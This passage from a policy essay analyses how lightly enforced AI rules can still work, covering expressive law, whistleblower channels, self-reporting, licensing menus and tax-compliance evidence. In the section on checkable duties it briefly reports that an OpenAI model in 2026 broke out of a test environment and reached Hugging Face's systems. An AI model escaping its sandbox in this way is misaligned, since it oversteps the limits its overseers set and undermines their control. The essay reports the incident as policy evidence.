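Teachers notice every late parent, so the chance of being fined was close to 1 and the expected penalty was about 10 shekels. If a parent would have paid 30 shekels to avoid feeling guilty before the fine, and only 15 after it, the total cost of being late fell from 30 shekels to about 25. A much larger fine would have deterred the same parent, even though they felt less guilty.

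Zurich may be another example. It raised its fine for not voting from 1 franc to 10, and abolishing the duty to vote had no significant effect on turnout. Funk suggests that people had come to see the fine as the price of staying at home, but calls the evidence speculative. Zurich was also the last to abolish the duty and had the lowest turnout beforehand, so the duty may already have lost most of its influence. In Singh's comparison, larger penalties did no worse than small ones, which suggests that they do not usually backfire.

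In Lane and colleagues' model, a penalty makes a violation look worse because only the least considerate people still commit it, whereas in the day-care study, the fine made lateness look more acceptable. The effect depends on whether people see the payment as a punishment or as a charge. Parents had some reason to see the fine as a charge, since it was small and predictable, and a day-care centre already sells childcare by the month. A fine under the AI Act is harder to mistake for a fee. But if developers could expect to settle every dispute over training data for a modest sum, some might well treat the settlement as the price of the data.

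### Conditions for relying on little enforcement

Disapproval depends on s as well as D, so the conduct should be visible to people whose opinion the violator values. If nobody can find out about a violation, only guilt can deter it. Guilt is enough for some people, such as those who pay a barely enforced church tax in Bavaria, but a legislator shouldn't expect it to be enough for everyone.

Complying also has to involve little sacrifice. Voting takes an hour or so, and a smoker can step outside. If a journalist would give up 100 euros to avoid guilt and disapproval, those feelings may be enough to make them add a label, but similar feelings are unlikely to outweigh the millions a manager could save by not licensing books.

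People should also broadly agree with the rule. Abolishing the duty to vote had the largest effect in Aargau, where turnout had been about 80 percent, compared with 40 to 50 percent in the other three cantons. A duty probably influences people more when most of them accept it. *Inexpressive Law* (Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim, 2010) presents a model in which new laws can fail to have expressive effects when they conflict with entrenched norms, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson have modelled a similar conflict. Nadler gives copyright as a case where social norms strongly favour what the law forbids. Even rigorous enforcement may backfire in such a case by revealing how many people break the law.

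The rule should also apply to organisations with compliance staff, who know what it requires and can build it into forms and software. Procedures help most when several employees would have to take part in a violation, because any one might object.

Researchers have not tested these conditions together. *Normative Ambiguity, Social Norms, and the Expressive Power of Law* notes that empirical studies have focused on whether law has expressive power at all, and less on when that power is strong or weak.

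Labelling rules could meet all four conditions at a newspaper whose editors know how each article was produced, but a freelancer working alone has no compliance staff or colleagues to notice a violation. Restrictions on training data apply mainly to companies with compliance staff and engineers who would know about a violation, but obeying can be expensive and the companies' leaders may not accept that the rule is right. A limit on private computing power would meet almost none of the conditions for a man who wants to build a model in his basement, because he has no colleagues or compliance staff and can obey only by giving up the model.

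## The view that unenforceable rules do harm

Critics of unenforceable rules think it is harmful to keep a rule that meets none of these conditions and that most people ignore, even though a few people may obey it. But these critics often treat three different complaints as one.

One complaint is that unenforceable rules let officials choose whom to punish. If nine in ten journalists leave out the label, an official who resents a newspaper's reporting can investigate that newspaper and will probably find a real violation. Another is that such rules put honest people at a disadvantage to those who cheat. The last is that they may weaken respect for law, because people who get used to ignoring one rule may start to ignore others.

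The loss to honest people follows from the deterrence condition. If leaving out a label saves 100 euros on average, as in the earlier example, a journalist who labels 50 articles a year is 5,000 euros worse off than a competitor who labels none. Without the rule, neither would have to pay for labelling. The rule imposes this loss only on people who label because the law requires it, since the others would have labelled anyway. The other two complaints depend on how officials and citizens behave.

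### Officials who ignore their own rules

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king who fails in eight ways to make law. In the last, the king publishes a well-drafted code and then decides cases in ways that have nothing to do with it. Fuller concluded that a legal system requires congruence, meaning that officials must act according to the rules they have declared. A government asks citizens to follow its published rules and in return assures them that it will judge them by those rules. If officials judge people by other rules or by none, citizens have less reason to follow the published ones.

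Officials can meet Fuller's congruence requirement without catching everyone. An office that misses most unlabelled articles still applies the declared rule if it treats all the ones it finds the same way. Officials violate the requirement when they enforce the rule selectively, knowing of many violations but letting nearly all of them pass and punishing a few for reasons they don't state. Outsiders may struggle to distinguish selective enforcement from a low detection rate, because they can't see which violations the office knew about.

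In *Doesn't everybody jaywalk?*, Wylie and Gantman (2022) studied "phantom rules", their term for written rules that people often break and officials rarely enforce. Their American examples include bans on jaywalking, cycling on the pavement and downloading music without paying.

In one experiment, 409 people watched what appeared to be another player, actually a computer program, divide points with a third player. The rules banned fractions of a point, but participants learned that earlier observers had rarely enforced the ban. The program always broke the ban once. In some games it also kept most of the points, which the rules allowed. Participants were more likely to cancel the game over the fraction in those games, although cancelling cost them a bonus.

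In another experiment, 207 people read stories about everyday offences. In one, a man uses marijuana on a park bench after either politely asking a stranger the time or trying to provoke the stranger. Across all the stories, an estimated 60 percent thought the police should step in when the offender had also behaved badly in some legal way, compared with 44 percent when he hadn't. In a later experiment with 263 people, participants thought punishing the man for the marijuana was slightly less justified if a bystander had criticised him for the provocation and he had looked sorry.

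Wylie and Gantman conclude that people use phantom rules to punish conduct that no rule forbids. They partly accept another possible explanation, which is that a man who provokes strangers looks likely to cause more trouble, and remorse makes him look less likely to. They also expected bad behaviour to affect views on punishment more for phantom rules than for serious offences such as using cocaine, but that difference was not statistically significant. Ratings for the serious offences were already close to the maximum, so they had little room to rise.

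The participants were ordinary people, not officials, but there are real cases of the same kind. *Legal inflation and defective laws* (Juarez-Garcia, 2026) describes how police in Shreveport, Louisiana, enforced a largely ignored ban on sagging trousers, with Black men making up 96 percent of the 726 arrests. *Strictness Aids Hypocrisy*, from Overcoming Bias, suggests that strict rules are prone to this because the stricter a rule is, the more often people are willing to overlook a violation, and the more it matters whether the enforcer likes the violator.

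Police enforcing a ban on sagging trousers can see who is breaking it, so they use their discretion in choosing whom to stop. Officials enforcing an AI rule whose violations are hidden would use discretion earlier, in choosing whose files to open.

### Whether widespread evasion shows that a law should go

Juarez-Garcia goes further than Fuller and argues that some laws should not exist because people ignore them. He calls a law defective if most people break it and officials enforce it inconsistently, whether or not its aim is good. He argues that voters and legislators are poor at spotting such laws in advance, because voters have little reason to study legislation and tend to judge it by party. He considers conduct better evidence of what people want. If people keep breaking a law despite the risk of punishment, and officials don't consistently punish them, both groups show that they would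 rather not have it.

He therefore proposes a "rule of obsolescence" that would remove such laws automatically, for example after a set number of years without a court case. Legislators could pass a law again if they still wanted it.

Tax law is a good test of the argument. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) cites estimates that people in Greece evaded 30 percent of the taxes they owed in 2011, compared with 7 percent in the United Kingdom. If most Greek businesses hid something and officials pursued them inconsistently, which is plausible, Greek tax law would have been defective. But repealing it would have given up the 70 percent that people did pay, and few evaders would have wanted to lose everything those taxes funded.

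This argument wrongly infers which rules people want from whether they follow them. Someone who evades tax shows that they would rather not pay while others do, which is different from wanting nobody to pay. Similarly, the journalist may leave the label off her own article and still want to know which of the articles she reads came from a machine.

Juarez-Garcia accepts that his rule could remove good laws, such as a ban on slavery. He replies that laws rarely change deeply entrenched norms, so little would be lost. But in an example from Acemoglu and Jackson, American civil rights laws, once enforced, fundamentally changed conduct in the South, where racial discrimination had been very common. Widespread evasion is a good reason to re-examine a law, but automatic repeal would remove some laws that better enforcement could have saved.

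The argument also does not count against every rule that is hard to monitor. Juarez-Garcia calls a law "improvable" if most violations stay hidden but officials act consistently on those they learn about. He thinks this is the case with domestic violence, and for such laws he recommends making violations easier to report. A labelling rule would be improvable if officials treated every proven violation alike. It would become defective if everyone knew that journalists ignored it and that officials acted only occasionally.

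### How a strict law can silence witnesses

Acemoglu and Jackson's model helps explain how similar laws can succeed in one country and fail in another. In the model, each person chooses how far to go in some harmful activity, such as hiding income from the tax authority, and is then randomly paired with a partner who can see what they do. People differ in how much they would like to hide, but they also want to hide about as much as their partner does, because it is awkward for one firm to declare a sale that the other conceals.

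The law sets a maximum level. Inspectors observe any given pair with a small probability, e. If they don't, a violation comes to light only if the partner reports it. A partner who obeys the law gains by reporting, because the violator then has to come down to the legal maximum, which does less harm and brings the two closer together. A partner who is also breaking the law keeps quiet, since an investigation would expose both of them. If v is the share of people who break the law, a violator's detection probability is

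p = e + (1 − e) × (1 − v).

Suppose inspectors observe 2 percent of pairs. Then p is about 90 percent if one person in ten breaks the law, but only about 12 percent if nine in ten do, even though the inspectors observe the same share of pairs.

When legislators tighten such a law, people must give up more to obey it, and some stop complying. They can no longer report anyone, so the chance of being caught, p, falls and more people break the law. Unless the fine is very large, the same law can lead to either universal obedience or widespread violation, depending on what people expect of each other. This is another reason to doubt that evasion shows a law is bad.

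The effect reverses if a partner's conduct harms the other person enough. People then obey a stricter law so that they can report their partner.

Legislators can sometimes avoid the collapse by tightening the law gradually. Suppose developers take 50 percent of their training text without permission, and each new developer has to work with an established one that still does so. If their percentages differ by g points, each loses g² thousand euros. Inspectors catch 2 percent of violators and fine each one 5 million euros, so the expected fine is 100,000 euros.

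If legislators cut the limit to 10 percent at once, a newcomer that obeys is 40 points below its partner, which costs it 1.6 million euros, so it breaks the law instead. The partner doesn't report it, because forcing the newcomer down to 10 percent would cost the partner 1.6 million too. If legislators first cut the limit to 45 percent, obeying costs a newcomer only 25,000 euros, which is less than the expected fine. The next newcomers work with developers at 45 percent, so a further cut to 40 costs them 25,000 as well. Eight such cuts reach 10 percent with no increase in fines or inspections.

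This example leaves out what each developer would prefer to do on its own. Acemoglu and Jackson prove that sudden and gradual changes in the law have different effects when inspectors see little and people care far more about matching their partner than about their own preferences. After a sudden change, every newcomer at first breaks the law and some violation persists, whereas a gradual path to the same limit can keep everyone compliant. The assumption about preferences is doubtful for training data, because a developer that gains from forbidden books may not care much whether its partners use them.

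In the model, one badly designed law could also weaken another without anyone losing respect for law. Suppose there are two laws, and breaking either makes it unsafe to report violations of the other. Adding a second law about as strict as the first improves compliance with the first, because people who obey both can still report others. But if the second law is so strict that most people break it, fewer people can safely report violations of the first, and compliance with the first falls. For example, an engineer who has illegally trained a model at home may hesitate to tell the authorities what her employer trains on. Acemoglu and Jackson expect that an amnesty for violators who come forward would greatly increase reporting.

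The paper illustrates its model with examples and does not test it, but reports from insiders do matter. In a 2014 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which the paper cites, tips first revealed 42 percent of frauds and law enforcement agencies detected 2 percent. A developer's engineers could provide such tips, and a strict rule could discourage them from doing so. This harm does not arise when a violator works alone, because there are no witnesses.

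### Whether an unjust law makes people break others

The complaint that unenforceable rules weaken respect for law is old. Towards the end of Prohibition in the United States, for example, prominent leaders worried that widespread drinking had weakened obedience to other laws. Nadler's *Flouting the Law* (2005) reports three experiments on a related claim, that people who see one law as unjust become more willing to break unrelated ones.

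In the first, 98 students read news stories that made three laws or proposals seem either just or unjust. One law let the government seize property under certain circumstances. The students then estimated, in what they thought was a separate study, how likely they were to commit eight common offences, including speeding, parking illegally and copying software. Those whose stories made the laws seem unjust gave higher estimates overall, by 0.41 standard deviations, which is between a small and a medium effect by the usual convention.

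These were statements about future conduct, made shortly after participants read the stories. Nadler didn't observe anyone breaking a law or measure how long the effect lasted. An annoyed student may give a higher rating on a questionnaire but still park where she usually does.

The other two experiments measured a decision instead. Participants learned about a real man who walked away while his friend attacked a young girl and then killed her. Some read that the man who walked away went to prison for a year, and others that he was not punished. They all then acted as jurors in an invented case, in which a homeless man had clearly stolen a shopping trolley and faced life in prison if convicted. The judge's instructions required a guilty verdict, so anyone who voted "not guilty" was disobeying the law.

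Among 228 students, the first story made no overall difference, with 43 percent voting "not guilty" after the unjust outcome and 41 percent after the just one. Women's votes shifted in the direction Nadler expected, while men's shifted in the opposite direction. When she repeated the experiment online with 149 adults, the story made a large difference, with no sign of a gap between men and women.

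| Outcome of the first case | Students voting "not guilty" | Online adults voting "not guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust (no punishment) | 43% | 39% |
| Not told about the case | 40% | 24% |
| Just (a year in prison) | 41% | 16% |

Even among the adults, neither group differed significantly from those who hadn't heard about the first case. The unjust outcome may have encouraged disobedience, the just outcome may have discouraged it, or both. Disobeying a judge to spare someone a life sentence is also very different from breaking a law for one's own benefit.

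More importantly, all three experiments test the effect of injustice, not lack of enforcement. The man in the first case escaped punishment, but participants didn't learn of a rule that everyone was breaking and getting away with it. People might see an unenforced labelling rule as unjust if they knew it cost honest journalists money, but they might also find it merely pointless or never hear of it. Nadler's results make it plausible that a law widely seen as unjust does some damage to other laws, but they are no direct evidence that an unenforced law does.

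### The example of speed limits

Defenders of lightly enforced rules can reply that drivers break speed limits every day without evidently becoming more lawless in general. Nadler's own data partly support this reply. The students in her study thought they were very likely to speed and very unlikely to drive drunk, so their readiness to break one traffic law had not spread to another.

Wylie and Gantman also found that people consider such rules less legitimate than other laws. On a seven-point scale, 155 participants gave laws against offences like jaywalking and loitering an average legitimacy rating of 4.0, compared with 6.0 for laws against more serious offences such as stealing and drunk driving. Someone who already considers jaywalking a lesser offence can ignore the ban without changing their opinion of the law against theft.

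This is only indirect evidence, because nobody knows how law-abiding the same drivers would be if the police enforced every speed limit. Speeding is also easier to police than most of the conduct that AI rules cover. An officer can measure a car's speed in seconds, so even a driver who expects some leeway has a reason not to exceed the limit by much.

The complaint about discretion still applies to speed limits, however. Economist Writing Every Day's *Rules, Discretion, and Privilege* (2021) describes research by Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello on the speeds that officers write on tickets. These speeds cluster below a threshold for harsher punishment when the driver is white and above it when the driver is black. This suggests that officers apply the same rule unequally, sparing white drivers the harsher penalty more often.

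Legislators can reduce this kind of discretion by forbidding only what they want officials to punish. The AI Act partly does this by exempting text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for, so officials don't have to overlook journalists who use a chatbot to tidy a paragraph. But the exemption also makes violations harder to prove.

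## The view that duties should be placed where they can be checked

To enforce the AI Act's labelling rule, an official may have to establish whether anyone reviewed an article before publication, which the official can't tell from the article. On the fourth view, this is a drafting problem. Before legislators forbid something, they should ask who could see a violation and what evidence it would leave. If it would leave no usable evidence, they should attach the duty to something related that can be checked. For example, tax authorities cannot watch people earn their wages, so the law makes employers report what they pay.

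### Reporting and blocking by third parties

Third-party reporting gives the tax authority a second account of the same fact. If an employee declares 30,000 euros and her employer reports 40,000, a computer can find the mismatch without an inspection. The probability p of detecting evasion on such wages is therefore close to 1, and people evade far less tax on them than on income that only they know about.

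The third party has to know the fact and have little to gain from hiding it. An employer who pays in cash to avoid payroll taxes won't report the wages, just as partners who both break the law keep quiet in Acemoglu and Jackson's model. In the journalist's case, the best-informed third party is the company that runs the chatbot. It could search its records for text that later appeared in newspapers and report the matches. But it would have to store and search the conversations of millions of people, almost none of whom broke the rule. The journalist could also avoid the search by running a model on her own laptop.

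Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, analysed a stronger measure, gatekeeper liability, which penalises private parties who could disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. An accountant who is liable for a client's fraud, for instance, has a reason not to approve false accounts. If the gatekeeper blocks a violation, nobody has to detect it afterwards. The authority can concentrate on supervising the gatekeepers, who are usually fewer and easier to find than their customers.

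But gatekeepers have an incentive to block too much. Suppose a website earns 5 euros from each article it publishes and pays a penalty of 1,000 euros for each one that is an unlabelled AI article. It expects to lose money on any article with more than a 0.5 percent chance of breaking the rule. If it puts the chance at 1 percent for a large group of articles, it rejects them all, turning away 99 compliant articles for every violation. Cutting the penalty to 100 euros raises the cut-off to 5 percent, so the website publishes the whole group, including the violations.

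*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than penalising the wrongdoers alone, and that this is very hard to show. The case for gatekeeper liability may be stronger for some AI rules, because direct penalties deter little when p is close to zero.

Gatekeepers also need supervision. Regulators already make some large firms reserve a right to inspect their business partners and put pressure on those that break the rules. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo considers this promising for regulators short of resources, but warns that a badly designed system would give firms unaccountable power. Firms that sell compliance advice may instead be too lenient with the clients who pay them. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) recommends giving wrongdoers credit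 for hiring outside experts only if those experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to be transparent.

### Required records and signed statements

Legislators can also make the regulated firm produce the evidence. Suppose a developer must list every dataset it trains on, and a named director must sign the list. If the developer produces no list, an inspector can prove the violation without knowing anything about the model. If the list leaves out the forbidden books, a single internal email may show that it is false, and the director who signed it is responsible.

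Placing duties where they can be checked mainly raises the chance of proving a violation. In the earlier example, the authority proved only a quarter of the violations it found, and p was 2.5 percent. If better records let it prove three quarters, p would rise to 7.5 percent without more inspections.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, takes this approach to the most powerful AI models. It requires large developers to publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks and bans materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law leaves companies to design and document their own safety practices but enables government bodies to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

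Published commitments let outsiders look for violations too. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation made in September 2026 by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog. The group alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. A missing document like this is much easier to notice than a false one. Companies may respond to such scrutiny by making vaguer commitments.

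### Protection and rewards for informants

Often only an insider can say that a signed statement is false. If n employees know about a violation and each independently has a probability t of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − t)ⁿ.

With a t of only 2 percent, that chance is about 33 percent for 20 engineers and 4 percent for two. The 33 percent figure is probably too high for a real company, because engineers with the same managers and the same fears tend to keep quiet together.

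Rewards and legal protection can raise t. Under American law, people who report pollution from ships can receive a share of the fine, but an AI engineer may have far more to lose than a sailor. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly 2 million dollars in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An engineer who helped to copy forbidden books would also risk punishment for the copying. Lower penalties for employees who report their firms would help, but Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, note that such schemes are rare.

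SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including a false statement about safety. For dangers that break no law, it protects only employees who are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents and have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and tell the board about reports every quarter.

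Earlier drafts of California's AI law also gave whistleblower protections to contractors and board members. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) found that legislators narrowed the protections in the last weeks before passage. A co-sponsor of the bill told the newspaper that AI companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity. The concern about secrets is reasonable, but contractors often test models for dangerous behaviour, so excluding them leaves some well-informed witnesses unprotected.

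A ban on retaliation is hard to enforce because an employer can usually give another reason for a dismissal. California law helps by shifting the burden of proof to the employer. But the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is small for a developer that SB 53 counts as large, since its annual revenue must exceed $500 million. LawAI points out that a lawsuit by the dismissed employee is a more serious threat than the fine. Federal law offers little protection for now. Bills before Congress in August 2026 would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, with no 50-casualty threshold.

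In the EU, people who work with a provider can write to the AI Office through a secure inbox. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can attach documents, use any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The Office launched the tool in November 2025, but eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* notes that EU law did not automatically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act from retaliation until 2 August 2026. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. These companies must identify themselves, which may discourage those that depend on the provider they are complaining about.

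There is little evidence on whether people use these channels. AI CERTs' *EU Whistleblower Tool Boosts AI Act Enforcement*, a vendor's article, found no published figures for the EU tool as of early 2026. It cites 20 whistleblower reports in 2024 under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act. Some AI insiders have gone public. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, posted a statement on X in September 2026 and then told the New York City Council that AI companies were being "extremely reckless", according to Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). Such cases reveal little about the official channels, since a successful confidential report might never become public.

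### Reduced penalties for confessing

Violators can also report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, proved that an authority can reward confessions without weakening deterrence. A violator who keeps quiet faces an expected penalty of p × F. If a violator who confesses pays exactly that amount for certain and faces no inspection, a violation costs the same on average either way, so the same people break the rule as before.

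Suppose inspectors check 3 percent of a million articles, each check shows whether a required label was left out, and the fine is 10,000 euros. The expected penalty is 300 euros. One journalist in ten would save more than that by leaving out the label, and does so. The authority now lets violators confess for 300 euros, or slightly less to give them a reason to come forward. All 100,000 confess, so inspectors check 3 percent of the remaining 900,000 articles, or 27,000 instead of 30,000. At 50 euros a check, this saves 150,000 euros.

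The inspections have to continue even if they never find a violator, because anyone who hides a violation must still face a 3 percent chance of a fine.

Processing confessions also costs money. If a check costs k and handling a payment costs d, each confession saves the authority

p × k − (1 − p) × d.

If p is 3 percent, a check costs 50 euros and paperwork costs 20 euros, each confession saves the authority 1.50 euros in checks but adds 19.40 euros in paperwork, a loss of 17.90 euros. The 100,000 confessions would therefore cost the authority about 1.8 million euros more than they saved. But if auditing a developer costs 500,000 euros, p is 5 percent and handling a confession costs 5,000 euros, each confession saves about 20,000 euros. Self-reporting therefore suits rules with expensive inspections better than rules that many people break in small ways.

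When violators are very unlikely to be caught, they will confess only if the payment for confessing is very small. A journalist with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being caught and fined 10,000 euros will pay no more than 1 euro to confess. She will keep quiet if the authority charges more, and a 1-euro payment deters nobody. Confessions at that price could still show how common violations are, but self-reporting only preserves the deterrence that inspections already provide. American law adds separate penalties for failing to report releases of hazardous substances, but a similar penalty for AI violations could be imposed only if someone discovered the failure to report.

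Kaplow and Shavell also expect some violators to stay silent because they underestimate the chance of being caught or know that their own chance is unusually low. A freelancer who works alone would not pay 300 euros just because that is the average violator's expected penalty. As in the day-care study, violators might also treat a guaranteed payment of 300 euros as the price of leaving out the label.

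### Licences that only compliant firms want

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* proposes a way to make non-compliant providers exclude themselves. A provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence limits how much the provider may charge, depending on how its model performs in the regulator's tests.

Suppose a provider pays a fee of 1 million euros to enter, then earns 20 million under a licence if its model passes a test and nothing if it fails. The regulator designs the test so that a non-compliant model passes at most 5 percent of the time. A provider with such a model expects to earn at most 1 million euros (5 percent of 20 million), so it cannot expect to profit from entering. A provider whose compliant model passes 80 percent of the time expects to earn 16 million. The regulator doesn't have to prove a violation, because the provider bears the risk of failing.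 The menu contains different tests so that every compliant provider can find one that makes entry worthwhile.

The researchers tried a version of this on two programs that distinguish land birds from water birds in photographs. One often relied on the background instead of the bird, which the imagined regulation discouraged. With a fee of 15 and maximum earnings of 250, the better program's licence earned the maximum, while the other program's licence never earned back the fee.

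The scheme works only if tests reveal whether a model complies. A regulator who sees only outputs might test whether a model gives dangerous advice, but according to the study, rules about a model's unobservable internal properties are unenforceable. A ban on training with certain books is similarly hard to enforce, unless the books affect the outputs in a recognisable way.

The study proves that a perfect menu also requires every random mixture of non-compliant models to count as non-compliant. Suppose a rule requires more than 80 percent correct answers in both English and Welsh. One model scores 96 percent in English and 66 in Welsh, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. If the provider sends each question to one of them at random, the service scores 81 percent in both languages and passes. A regulator that sees only the answers cannot tell this service from a single model that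 scores 81 in both, so it has to admit both or reject both.

A rule based on average scores would meet that condition. If the average had to exceed 85 percent, no mixture of failing models could pass. But a model that scored 100 in English and 72 in Welsh would pass, while a model that scored 81 in both would fail, even though it would serve Welsh speakers better.

Self-exclusion also has an effect only if providers need a licence to do business. The man in the basement would never apply.

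### What a checkable duty can miss

The Welsh example shows that when a rule regulates a substitute, firms can satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose. A duty can also miss its purpose without any evasion. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but most of its definition of these incidents depends on harm that has already happened, such as death or injury. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the incident.

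A substitute may also be hard to check. SB 53 applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as having publicly crossed that threshold. Others may have crossed it without saying so, and a regulator would need further evidence to find out.

Duties to keep records and run tests also favour large firms, because much of the cost is the same whatever the firm's size. A record-keeping system that costs 200,000 euros a year takes 10 percent of revenue at a start-up that earns 2 million, but 0.02 percent at a company that earns a billion. Legislators can exempt small firms, as SB 53 does from its heavier duties, but the exempted firms then produce less evidence.

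O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, suggest that some rules should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Waiting would make routine duties, such as compiling test results, easier for start-ups to meet, but it would also delay protection against existing risks. And if AI can produce compliance documents at almost no cost, inspectors will have to check more carefully whether those documents describe what the company does.

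## Do people comply when they will not be caught? Evidence from tax

Tax authorities examine only a small share of returns, but people in rich countries pay most of the tax they owe. Defenders of lightly enforced rules see this as evidence that many people obey out of duty. Supporters of the deterrence view reply that tax offices can detect most evasion without an audit, so taxpayers who look dutiful may have no chance to cheat. If duty rather than detection explains most tax compliance, there is much more reason to hope that people will widely obey an AI rule even when violations are unlikely to be detected.

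### The puzzle of low audit rates

In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's reasoning to income tax. In their model, a taxpayer decides how much income to declare without knowing whether an inspector will audit her. If no audit comes, she keeps every euro of tax that she evades. If one does, she has to pay that euro after all, plus a penalty of r euros. Someone who cares only about the average outcome evades whenever

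p < 1 / (1 + r),

which is the deterrence condition turned round. If the penalty equals the evaded tax, r is 1, and evasion pays on average unless p reaches 50 percent.

A taxpayer who dislikes risk evades less, but the model still predicts a great deal of evasion. Suppose she earns 40,000 euros, owes 10,000 in tax, and dislikes risk so much that halving her income would hurt as much as doubling it would please her. If the penalty equals the evaded tax and p is her chance of being caught, she would want to evade 30,000 × (1 − 2p) euros of tax. When p is 1 percent, this is 29,400 euros, far more than she owes, so she declares nothing. She starts to declare some income only when p exceeds a third.

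The IRS, the US federal tax authority, audits well under 1 percent of individual returns. Yet taxpayers paid about 85 percent of what they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time, according to projections Johnson describes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*.

Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014), in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, set out three explanations that economists have proposed for why most people pay their taxes even though few are audited. One is that employers and banks report so much to the tax office that the audit rate greatly understates the chance of being caught. Another is that taxpayers overestimate the chance of an audit, as surveys suggest they do. The third is that they pay because they think they should. *From the Lab to the Field* (2016), a review of tax experiments, leans towards a mixture of these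 explanations. It accepts that employees can hardly evade tax that their employers withhold, but argues that compliance is too high for coercion alone to explain, because most countries cannot audit many taxpayers.

### Income that someone else reports

A Danish experiment compared income that others report to the tax authority with income that only the filer reports. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Inspectors thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The following year, the tax authority sent randomly selected people in both halves letters threatening an audit.

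The audits found that people had hidden only about 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported, but roughly 40 percent of the income that nobody else reported. Since third parties reported about 95 percent of all income, people hid only around 2 percent overall. Both the earlier audits and the threatening letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income. Neither affected income that third parties reported, where there was almost no evasion to deter.

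A duty to pay tax covers both kinds of income, so duty alone cannot explain the gap. The evidence the researchers had on people's values does not support the objection that the self-employed differ from employees, for instance because people who like to evade tax choose jobs that let them. Danish church members, for example, evade less tax than other Danes on average, but Dwenger and colleagues note that the difference disappears after accounting for church members having less self-reported income.

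Duty may still explain some of the compliance in the experiment. People declared around 60 percent of the income that nobody else reported, although few of them could normally expect an audit. But a plumber who declares no income while advertising for customers and driving a new van may attract an inspector's attention. Someone who hides everything may therefore be far more likely to be audited than the average audit rate suggests, and nobody can tell from the Danish figures how much of the income people declared only because they feared being caught.

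American figures show a similar pattern. The IRS estimates that people misreport 1 percent of income when a third party reports it and withholds tax from it. The rate rises to 6 percent when the third party reports the income but doesn't withhold tax, and to 55 percent when third parties report little or none of it, as with many sole proprietors. These remain the latest official rates. The projections for 2022 rest on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, and the IRS had not published the update due in autumn 2025 by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

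The 55 percent is less certain than the 1 percent, because auditors miss a lot of income. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the office that audits the US government for Congress, explains that the IRS adjusts its audit results upwards for income that examiners probably failed to find. This nearly doubles its estimate of the tax lost to underreporting by individuals, from 145 billion to 278 billion dollars a year. The IRS also cannot separate deliberate evasion from honest mistakes, and a sole proprietor working from receipts has more opportunities for mistakes than an employee who copies a number from a form. Still, only a very large error could explain the gap between 1 and 55 percent.

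In the 2025 financial year, the IRS received 4.47 billion reports from third parties, according to TimeTrex's *IRS Data Book*, a summary of official statistics. That is about 27 for every individual tax return, although some of the reports concern businesses. The audit rate is therefore a poor measure of the chance that the IRS will notice missing wages. Third-party reports also make people think they are more likely to be caught. IRS officials told GAO that people have more reason to comply because they know the IRS receives the same information.

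### A paper trail between firms

Wages and a sole proprietor's takings differ in more ways than who reports them, so a better test would compare cases where only the records differ. Dina Pomeranz came close to this in two randomised experiments with more than 400,000 firms in Chile, published in 2015 as *No Taxation without Information*.

Chile's value-added tax gives many buyers a reason to keep evidence against the seller. A shop that buys goods for 100,000 pesos pays its supplier another 19,000 in tax, which it can subtract from the tax it owes on its own sales. So it wants a receipt, which leaves a record of the supplier's sale. A household that buys from the shop cannot subtract the tax, so it does not have this reason to ask for a receipt.

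In one experiment, a tax authority warned randomly chosen firms that it would monitor them more closely. The warning had less effect on reported sales to other firms, which leave a paper trail, than on reported sales to final consumers. This is what one would expect if the paper trail had already deterred firms from hiding sales to other firms.

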